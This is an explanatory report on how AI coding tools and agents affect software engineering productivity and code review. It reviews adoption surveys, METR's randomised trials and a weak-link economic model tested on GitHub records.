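# How large language models are changing the way engineers write and review code

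## How code is written and reviewed, and what the tools now do

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. Since 2022, software companies have sold tools that use these models to help engineers write programs. The early tools completed the line an engineer was typing. Current ones can take a written request, search a company's code, change it, run tests and return the finished work. Engineers adopted these tools quickly, and they now spend a growing part of their job reading code that a model wrote.

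### From a bug report to a release

A customer might complain that an online shop won't accept 29 February as a delivery date. Someone at the shop opens an *issue*, an entry in a shared list that describes a fault or a task. The engineer who picks it up makes a *branch*, a separate copy of the code that can be changed without disturbing anyone else's work. The fault is in a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The engineer corrects it and adds a *test*, a short program that will fail if the fault comes back. The engineer then saves both edits as a *commit*, a bundle of changes with a description, which anyone can later undo.

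Next the engineer opens a *pull request*, which proposes one or more commits for the shared codebase and asks others to check them. In this check, called *code review*, a colleague who did not write the change reads it, asks questions and may request alterations, which the engineer makes in another commit. Once the colleague approves, one of them *merges* the pull request, which adds the correction to the shared code. The correction reaches customers with the next *release*, a packaged version of the program with a version number and a list of changes, which may also include weeks of other people's work. If the correction breaks something else, someone will *revert* it with a further change that undoes it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes much the same sequence on GitHub, the website where a large share of the world's programmers store code and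 coordinate their work. The study follows more than 100,000 of them.

Teams review code for several reasons, the most obvious being to catch defects. In the shop's case, a reviewer might notice that the corrected function wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. Reviewers also suggest improvements to code that already works. For example, they might point out that the programming language has a well-tested calendar function, so the shop does not need to maintain its own. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterwards two people understand how the shop handles dates, and either can repair the code when the other is away. Finally, once a colleague has approved the change, the whole team is responsible for it instead of the author alone. *Automated review*, in which an AI system writes the comments or gives the approval instead of a person, can help with defects and improvements, but it does not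 give the team a second person who understands the code.

### Routine work and judgement work

Even this small repair involves different kinds of work. Correcting the leap-year function takes a minute and little thought once someone knows it is wrong. Finding that out requires diagnosis, because the customer saw only a rejected date. Whether the shop should promise deliveries on that day at all is a business decision that programming can't settle.

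Routine work includes boilerplate (the standard code that every program of a certain type needs), tests, documentation, simple fixes, and dependency updates, which bring in newer versions of the outside code a program relies on. Judgement work covers deciding what to build, designing how the parts fit together, and diagnosing faults whose cause is unclear. Early on, engineers hoped to use AI mostly, but not only, for routine work. In *The State of Developer Experience and Developer Productivity*, a report from the programming-tool company JetBrains, 62% of developers wanted to use AI for boilerplate and repetitive code and 57% for generating tests, but 58% wanted it for understanding and fixing bugs, which involves diagnosis.

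They have since got some of what they wanted. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which covers the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% use it to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live ones that customers depend on. The gap probably comes from how much harm a mistake can do and how easily someone can spot it. Difficulty alone does not explain it, because debugging a program on one's own machine and troubleshooting a live system both take diagnosis.

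Among 14,304 respondents in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. This also suggests that engineers hand over work when it is easy to check, whether or not the work was once hard. What they hand over changes as models improve and teams write better tests, but people may still have to make the judgements. Demirer and colleagues note that AI can propose designs and features too, but someone must still evaluate the proposals and choose.

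### Three generations of tools

*Autocomplete* came first. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used assistant of this kind, in June 2022. As the engineer types in an editor, the tool suggests the next few lines based on the surrounding code or a comment in plain English. For the leap-year function, the engineer might type its name, see the whole calculation appear in grey, and accept or ignore it. The engineer still decides where every line goes. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many programmers also asked chatbots questions and copied the answers across by hand, until Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, built chat into the editor in September 2023.

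*Coding agents* began to appear in early 2025. An agent reads the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. An engineer supervises a synchronous agent while it works. For example, the engineer might ask it to find out why delivery dates on 29 February fail and fix the problem, then watch it search, approve or reject its edits, and step in when it goes wrong. The engineer remains responsible for putting the result into the codebase. Some agents, such as Cursor's, run inside an editor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also run from the command line, a window where the user types instructions to the computer.

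An asynchronous agent works alone until it has a result to review. GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025. Engineers assign it an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the engineer, who can ask for revisions or merge. The engineer's part shrinks to describing the task and checking the result. Demirer and colleagues caution that the two kinds of agent are no longer clearly distinct, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way; the size of the task and the closeness of supervision matter more than the product's name.

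Asynchronous agents change the role of code review more than earlier tools did. An engineer who types a change, even with autocomplete, sees each line before a colleague reviews it. When an agent writes the pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow agents' pull requests, cites earlier researchers who describe this as a shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review.

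### How many engineers use them, and for how much of their code

Nearly all professional developers now use AI in some form, but the figures vary considerably with the question asked. The easiest question to say yes to is whether anyone at the workplace uses AI tools. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents to a European survey by the jobs site DevITJobs said yes, while 59% reported extensive use.

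The best source on coding agents is probably JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers to resemble the world's developers, including a correction for having too many of its own customers in the sample. It also sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In the survey, 90% of developers used an agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily. Their choice of tool changes fast. Use of Claude Code rose from 18% of developers in January to 39% by the summer, while use of GitHub Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year.

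Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a much lower figure for April, when 37% of respondents used AI agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers alone it was 40%. A month or two between surveys can hardly explain the gap between 40% and 68%. The wording may explain some of it, since Stack Overflow asked about agents for "development or otherwise" and people disagree about which tools count as agents. The samples differ too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, mostly after seeing it on the company's own site, blog or mailing list. That survey's question about AI use also changed in 2026, so the rise from the 44% who used AI tools in 2023, a figure in Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), is better evidence that use has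 grown than of how much it has grown.

Studies that examine code find less use of AI tools than surveys do. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an estimate by Romain Robbes and colleagues that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's store of code) used coding agents in February 2026. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces such as commit labels, configuration files and branch names. But engineers can use an agent without leaving any of these traces, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) points out that they then can't be distinguished from engineers who don't use one. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which looked only at new projects, found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample, with much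 agent activity still undetected.

It is harder to say how much of the code itself comes from AI, because there is no agreed way to count it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after it is merged, cites a news report that AI generates 75% of Google's new code. A percentage like that could refer to characters that engineers accepted from autocomplete, lines in commits that an agent made, or anything that passed through an AI tool before reaching the codebase. These three counts would differ widely.

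For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked developers to divide the code they had produced for work in the previous month into three classes. On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves without any. These shares add up to 112%, mostly because developers picked a range for each class and JetBrains used the middle of that range. For example, a developer whose true shares were 42%, 35% and 23% would pick 41–60%, 21–40% and 21–40%, which count as 50.5%, 30.5% and 30.5% and add up to 111.5%. Scaling the averages to total 100% reduces the agents' share to roughly 42%.

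The survey gives each developer equal weight, however much code they produce. Developers who rely heavily on agents probably produce more lines than the rest, so agents' share of all new lines is probably higher than their share of the average developer's code. Use also varies widely. About 22% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, and one in five writes nothing without AI help, while about 23% still write most of their code by hand. Senior developers are more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code. Those who work mainly in C and C++, languages common in operating systems and devices, write the most by hand, 38% on average.

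### Four ways to measure the effect

Researchers measure what engineers gain from these tools in many different ways. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something closely related, with a typical study using five. Most of the evidence that matters here uses four measures.

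*Time per task* is the usual measure in experiments. Researchers give the tool to some engineers but not others and compare their times, which is the surest way to show that the tool caused the difference. The result depends heavily on the task, though, and an exercise that a researcher invented is a poor guide to repairs in a codebase that has grown for ten years. Timing also tends to stop when the author finishes, so it leaves out any extra time the reviewer needs.

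*Pull requests* are easy to count from company records and public repositories. The number that an engineer or team produces in a given period is called *throughput*. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that engineers there who took up command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They concede that the number of merged pull requests does not measure the value they deliver. A pull request may correct a single character or add a payment system, and an engineer who starts splitting work into smaller pieces will raise the count without doing more work.

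*Finished issues or releases* are closer to what users receive, but they take longer to appear and depend on many people besides the one with the new tool. Demirer and colleagues found that synchronous agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%, so any one of these figures alone would be a poor guide to the other two. They attribute the pattern to the stages of production where people remain the bottleneck.

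*Self-report* is the easiest measure to collect, and there is no real substitute for it on questions such as whether the work has become duller or more tiring. But it is weak evidence of speed. Wittig and colleagues found that studies of opinion and perception tend to be positive, while objective and statistically tested results include many more neutral and negative findings. Self-reports can also change sharply. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in one year, even though the tools improved. Developers may now be comparing their work with last year's AI-assisted week instead of with life before AI, or the people who answered may have changed, and the percentages alone are not enough to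 tell which.

These measures can conflict even when each is accurate. Suppose an agent halves the time our engineer needs for the leap-year fix. The engineer uses the spare hours to open two more pull requests, which wait for a colleague to review them, and the shop releases on the same Thursday as always. Time per task has halved and pull requests have tripled, but releases are no more frequent, and the engineer may well report a very productive week.

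Microsoft's engineers were already using Copilot for completion, chat and agent work in their editors when the command-line agents arrived. The 24% is therefore what one more kind of tool added for people who already had several. A study of engineers who started with no AI tools could produce a quite different number without contradicting this one.

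## Controlled experiments on speed and quality

Most of the early experiments on AI coding tools were *randomised controlled trials*, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Engineers who choose to use AI may already be faster than their colleagues, or have work that suits it better, so simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. Random assignment removes that problem if enough people take part and stay to the end.

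### Trials of autocomplete

In the most widely cited trial, from 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) recounts that those with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 55.8% faster. Google later tested a mix of completion, chat and help with pasting code on 96 of its engineers. They did a realistic task about 21% faster with the tools, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

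These exercises may make the tools look more useful than they are. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. The participants could also see the tests their program had to pass.

Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied Copilot in real work rather than invented tasks, running trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large firm they did not name. Over two to eight months, developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks a week, counted in pull requests, and junior developers gained the most. Some of that gain could come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The trials measured quality only roughly, by the share of builds (attempts to turn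 the code into a runnable program) that succeeded. That share fell at Accenture but showed no difference across the three companies together.

All of these trials predate the spread of coding agents. They are good evidence that autocomplete helped many programmers, and poor evidence about agents.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial with a fixed set of real work tasks. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had contributed to these projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour.

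Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on anyway, splitting any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Of the 246 issues, 136 were assigned to allow AI and 110 were not. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among Anthropic's best models at the time. Cursor already included an early agent.

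This design addresses the problem with pull requests. Developers described each task before knowing whether AI would be available, so splitting it into smaller pieces afterwards would not make it count for more. Each developer worked both with and without AI available, so the comparison did not depend on one group happening to contain better programmers. Developers reported their own times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and most recorded their screens.

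Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, random assignment had by chance put some of the longer tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

### Felt speed and measured speed

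The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had reduced it by 20%. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while their later estimate implied 80 minutes. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning researchers predicting 38% before they saw the results.

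The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without (1 would be a perfect match).

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, and somewhat more with no visible activity on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, since choosing between suggestions may be less tiring than typing. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were giving up speed to make the work easier.

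"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" reports evidence for five of 20 possible explanations for why developers were slower with AI. Developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects so well that it had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor had to know was not written down anywhere the model could read. Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up.

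The evidence counted against six other explanations, including weak models, an unfamiliar editor and developers secretly using AI on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Inexperience with Cursor was harder to rule out, although developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues call all of this analysis speculative because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions.

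If these explanations are right, the result should not apply to an engineer starting a small program or working in an unfamiliar codebase. Other research is roughly consistent with that. Wittig and colleagues found that junior developers usually gain more from AI, that results for senior developers are mixed, and that gains tend to shrink as tasks become more complex.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates what other trials might find if effects varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. The estimates range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers down. The METR trial is therefore strong evidence that its participants misjudged their speed, but much weaker evidence of how AI affected other developers' speed, even in early 2025.

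### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature. The method was much the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour.

METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The first trial's 19% slowdown was measured across all 16 of its developers, only ten of whom returned, so the two trials' results do not compare exactly the same people.

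*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust these numbers. The main reason is that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. They were probably the developers who expected the most from AI, and the lower pay likely made this selection problem worse.

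Participants could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, since it might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are small repairs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with an agent, a saving of 10%. The other four are tedious rewrites that each take 5 hours by hand and 2 hours with an agent, a saving of 60%. The table shows what a perfectly accurate trial would find on average, depending on which tasks the developer submits.

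| Tasks submitted | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 18.8 | −41% |
| Six repairs and two rewrites | 22 | 14.8 | −33% |
| Six repairs only | 12 | 10.8 | −10% |

The coin is fair in every row. The answer in the last row is correct for the six repairs, but it is a poor estimate for the developer's work as a whole, where AI saves four times as much.

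Developers can also abandon tasks after the coin flip. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If our developer submits all ten tasks but abandons every rewrite that has to be done without AI, the finished tasks without AI are all repairs and average 2 hours. Those with AI still include rewrites and average 1.88 hours, so comparing the averages shows a saving of only 6%. Adjusting for the forecast length of each task would correct part of this error, but it can't show how long the abandoned rewrites would have taken.

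Agents also made tasks harder to time. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and fix something else during the 40 minutes in between. Several developers told METR that they found it hard to report whether such a task took ten minutes or 50. Some also said that the quality of the finished work varied even when the tasks were equal, for example in how many tests they wrote.

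METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This seems right, but it assumes developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about AI's effect. If they held back tasks on which AI only felt faster, the missing tasks would bias the result much less. Still, developers would find it hard to mistake a 20-hour job for a two-hour one, so the direction of the bias is fairly certain, though its size is unknown.

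### Trials and surveys in 2026

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. For questions about the value of what they produced, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces eight pull requests along with the four documents. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which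 makes the gain look like 50%. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between 33% and 50%.

The gap widens when AI helps more with some tasks than with others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% measured on the old day's work and 200% measured on the new day's work. With a formula that values documents and pull requests equally, the gain in value is 124%. An engineer who says AI made them three times as fast could be right about the new day's work but be producing only a little more than twice the value.

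People may also overstate the value itself. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and judged both claims exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample may not be typical either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The old error of about 40 percentage points can't simply be subtracted from the new answers, because it comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025 and nobody knows whether it is still as large.

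Another solution is to let every participant use AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

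This design removes the main reasons for refusing to take part and prevents participants from holding back tasks. Counting only active human time also helps with the timing problem. But the study compares two models, so the 1.8 figure excludes any gains people with Opus 4.6 already had over working by hand. One optimisation task with a measurable goal is also a narrow sample of engineering, and it probably suits AI because an agent can check its progress by timing the script.

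A trial outside software engineering shows that a gain early in a project may not lead to more finished work. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) studied researchers who had not adopted coding agents by March 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, randomly gave 400 of them access to it and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to one.

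The same study shows why random assignment matters. Researchers who had chosen to use agents produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. Part of that difference may be due to the kind of researcher who adopts new tools early, rather than to the agents.

### Whether other engineers can maintain the code

An AI tool could save its user an hour but add two hours to the next engineer's work. To test this, Borg and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes and submitted 76 solutions, about half of them written with AI help. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

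Only the second phase used random assignment. In the first, developers used AI if they already preferred to. The AI users' median time was 30.7% shorter, but this could partly reflect differences between the two groups.

The second group of developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI help and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, with an interval from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. Borg and colleagues also scored the results with CodeHealth, a measure from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. Scores run from 1 to 10 and are lower for code with patterns that make it hard to understand. The averages were almost the same, at 8.49 for the code that began with AI help and 8.44 for the rest. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

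These results are evidence against a large maintenance penalty, but they can't rule out a smaller one, because the second phase needed at least 128 developers and had 75. With 75, the experiment had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues had to replace many recorded times with the developers' own estimates.

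Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an overcomplicated function worse, compared with 31% of the others. But they were also more likely to remove this kind of problem (20% against 9%). AI may have left more places in the code where developers could go wrong, and also more that were easy to simplify.

The second group also avoided some of the problems that AI can cause, because they received only solutions that had passed the acceptance tests and the original application had just 2,500 lines. In the first phase, one participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and an outside library, and that solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of its phase. CodeHealth is an average of quality across files and doesn't fall as their number grows, but developers still have to maintain the extra lines. Nobody in the first phase handed the entire task to an autonomous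 agent, so the result applies to developers who worked closely with assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor and usually saw the code as it was written.

### What random assignment leaves out

Random assignment can show whether a particular tool changed how long particular people took to do particular tasks. Measuring the effect on a team is much harder, because engineers affect each other's work. For example, two engineers might each write ten pull requests a week and review each other's. If one gets an agent and writes 14, the other has four more to review and might only have time to write eight. A trial comparing the two would measure a gain of 75%, even though their combined output rose by only 10%, from 20 to 22. Researchers could avoid most of this error by assigning the tool to whole teams, but they would need far more participants.

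METR also counted the time code authors spent, including on responding to reviewers, but not the time reviewers spent reading. Company records suggest that this omission matters, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that review takes longer after firms adopt agents.

Long-term effects are even harder to measure. Borg and colleagues followed each solution through one further change, usually within a few hours of work. Over hundreds of changes, a codebase may accumulate *technical debt*, the extra maintenance work later created by code that works now but is hard to alter, even if no single change is noticeably slower. Timed tasks also don't show whether engineers who use AI for years keep the skill to check its output. Separate experiments on learning have begun to address that question.

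A trial that followed teams for several years could measure these drawbacks, but the tools would change while it ran. METR's two trials started only about six months apart, and by the second, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

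## Why more code yields less finished software: an economic model and its test

An agent may halve the time it takes to write the leap-year fix, but the shop still releases the fix on the same Thursday. Economists explain such cases with the *weak-link hypothesis*: when a product needs several kinds of work, the kinds that don't speed up limit total output. Demirer and colleagues built a model of software production on this idea, tested it on GitHub's records, and published it in May 2026.

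### Six layers of production

The model has six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer after the first combines the output of the layer below with new effort. Someone has to turn lines into a correct file, bundle files into a coherent commit, and so on, which takes checking, coordination and design decisions. In symbols:

yₛ = [α·yₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − α)·eₛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

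Here yₛ is the output of layer s, yₛ₋₁ is that of the layer below, and eₛ is the effort at layer s. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much yₛ₋₁ and eₛ each matter, and the exponent ρ (rho) reflects how easily one can replace the other.

AI enters the model through the effort term. With *augmentation*, it makes a person's own effort more productive, as autocomplete does for someone typing code. With *partial automation*, AI produces the output itself, but that output counts only once a person has reviewed it. The effective amount is min(a, φh), the smaller of what the AI produced (a) and what people had time to review (φh), where h is the hours spent on review and φ (phi) is the amount a person can review in an hour.

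Suppose an agent opens 50 pull requests for the online shop in a week, and an engineer has five hours to review them and can review four an hour. Only the 20 that the engineer reviews count as finished software, and the other 30 are worth nothing. *Full automation* is the extreme case in which AI output needs no review, so all 50 count.

Demirer and colleagues assume that autocomplete helps people only with writing lines of code. Synchronous agents partly automate the writing of lines and files, and help people with commits and pull requests, for example by summarising changes. Asynchronous agents can produce everything up to and including the pull request. In the model, people still do all the work of assembling and releasing projects.

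### How much of a gain passes through

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, and nobody puts more effort into the next. Dividing the next layer's new output by its old output gives its growth factor, G:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Theta (θ) measures how much a layer's output depends on the layer below it. At θ = 0.5, 1% more code yields about 0.5% more output. θ replaces α because it also accounts for the starting amount of each input.

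The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without enough of the other. If it is close to 0, they combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra code alone yields almost nothing.

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, and we can set θ to 0.5 for illustration. If the amount of code doubles, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. Multiplying that by θ and adding 0.5 gives 0.5625, and raising this to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next layer produces 21% more. Using 1.21 as the new A gives an increase of about 9% for the layer after that.

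| Gain in output | Code doubles, σ = 0.25 | Unlimited code, σ = 0.25 | Code doubles, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer up | 21% | 26% | 41% |
| Two layers up | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Three layers up | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Five layers up | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

With unlimited code, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula gives 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. An agent that wrote infinitely fast would therefore raise the next layer by only 26%. Every σ below 1 imposes a ceiling like this, and the ceiling rises with σ. With θ still at 0.5, it is 100% at σ = 0.5 and 700% at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 the formula becomes G = A^θ, which has no ceiling.

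A tool's effect on releases also depends on which stage of the chain it improves. In this example, doubling pull requests, which are two layers below releases, raises releases by 9%, while doubling lines of code, which are five layers below, raises them by less than 1%. A small improvement to a late stage can therefore increase releases more than a large improvement to writing code.

### The test on GitHub

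To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on who used Copilot. They identified users of other tools by the traces those tools leave, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads.

Their method, a *matched event study*, aligns developers by the week they first used a tool. It compares each of them with a developer from the same time of year one year earlier who adopted none of the tools and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were also quietly using AI. Activity jumps while people try out a new tool, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

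Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding asynchronous ones brought it to 180%. But with all three generations of tools, the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by only 30%. Totals for all of GitHub fit this pattern. From early 2025, merged pull requests and new repositories both rose above their earlier trends, but pull requests rose by more.

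The cumulative figures are sums of separate estimates, one from people who started using autocomplete in 2022 and the others from people who started using agents in 2025. Because these groups had different starting points, the gains could arguably be compounded instead of added. Compounding would give about 230% for commits and 33% for releases, which makes the gap between them even wider.

The table shows the separate gains. The values in the "model" columns come from applying the formula to the measured gain in lines, with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75.

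| Layer | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Synchronous agents, measured | Synchronous agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | – | 741% | – |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose these values of σ and θ because they bring the formula closest to the measured results for autocomplete. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so its gain has to pass through every later layer. The overall steepness of the decline in that gain determines θ. The shape of the decline determines σ, because a low σ puts most of the loss at the first step, as in the fall from 228% to 51%.

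With these values, tripling the code and multiplying it by eight give almost the same result because both are close to the ceiling. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which Demirer and colleagues explain by the agents' help with later layers. The results for asynchronous agents fit that explanation. These agents raised commits by 34%, close to the model's 32%, but raised pull requests, which they open themselves, by 72% instead of the predicted 20%.

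This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Nobody separately measured how much the agents help at each layer, so almost any gain above the prediction would be consistent with the explanation. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the fitted values suggestive.

A review on the blog Muratbuffalo (2026) objects that programming is not a conveyor belt, since a single commit often changes fifty files, but it reaches a similar conclusion using *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a share P of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes 1/[(1 − P) + P/S] times as fast. Comparing commits with releases gives a P of about 35% for each generation of tools, so releases can increase by at most a little over 50%, however large S becomes.

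Amdahl's law is the pass-through formula with σ = 0.5, applied as if there were only one layer between commits and releases, so the agreement is not independent support for the model. The 35% is also steady partly because the calculation mixes separate and cumulative gains. If it used cumulative gains throughout, P would be 39% for synchronous agents.

### Other reasons for the drop

Developers may take up a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect on commits. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits, far below the 109% increase for synchronous agents.

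Autocomplete stands out much less from Docker, a tool that writes no code. Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines, opened 22% more pull requests and had 12% more releases, compared with 228%, 11% and 10% for autocomplete. Docker may make developers more productive, and some who adopted it in 2025 were probably using AI too. Still, the increase shrinks similarly from lines to releases for both tools, which suggests that some of the shrinkage comes from how the study measures each layer. This is a serious problem for the fitted σ and θ, which rest entirely on the autocomplete results.

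The randomised trials of Copilot at three companies only partly support Demirer and colleagues' estimates. The trials found about 26% more pull requests, which Demirer and colleagues consider consistent with their estimate of 36% more commits, but their estimate for pull requests is 11%.

The study also calculates a percentage change for each developer before averaging, so a person who goes from ten lines a week to 100 counts for more than one who goes from 5,000 to 6,000. With synchronous agents, the tenth of developers who had previously changed the fewest lines increased their output by about 13,000%, while output fell by 3% among the tenth who had changed the most. With both extremes excluded, the average increase still drops steeply, from 459% for lines to 119% for commits and 28% for releases. But among the most active tenth on each measure, commits rose by only 12% and releases did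 not rise. A company whose engineers already write code all day would probably see gains well below the headline figures.

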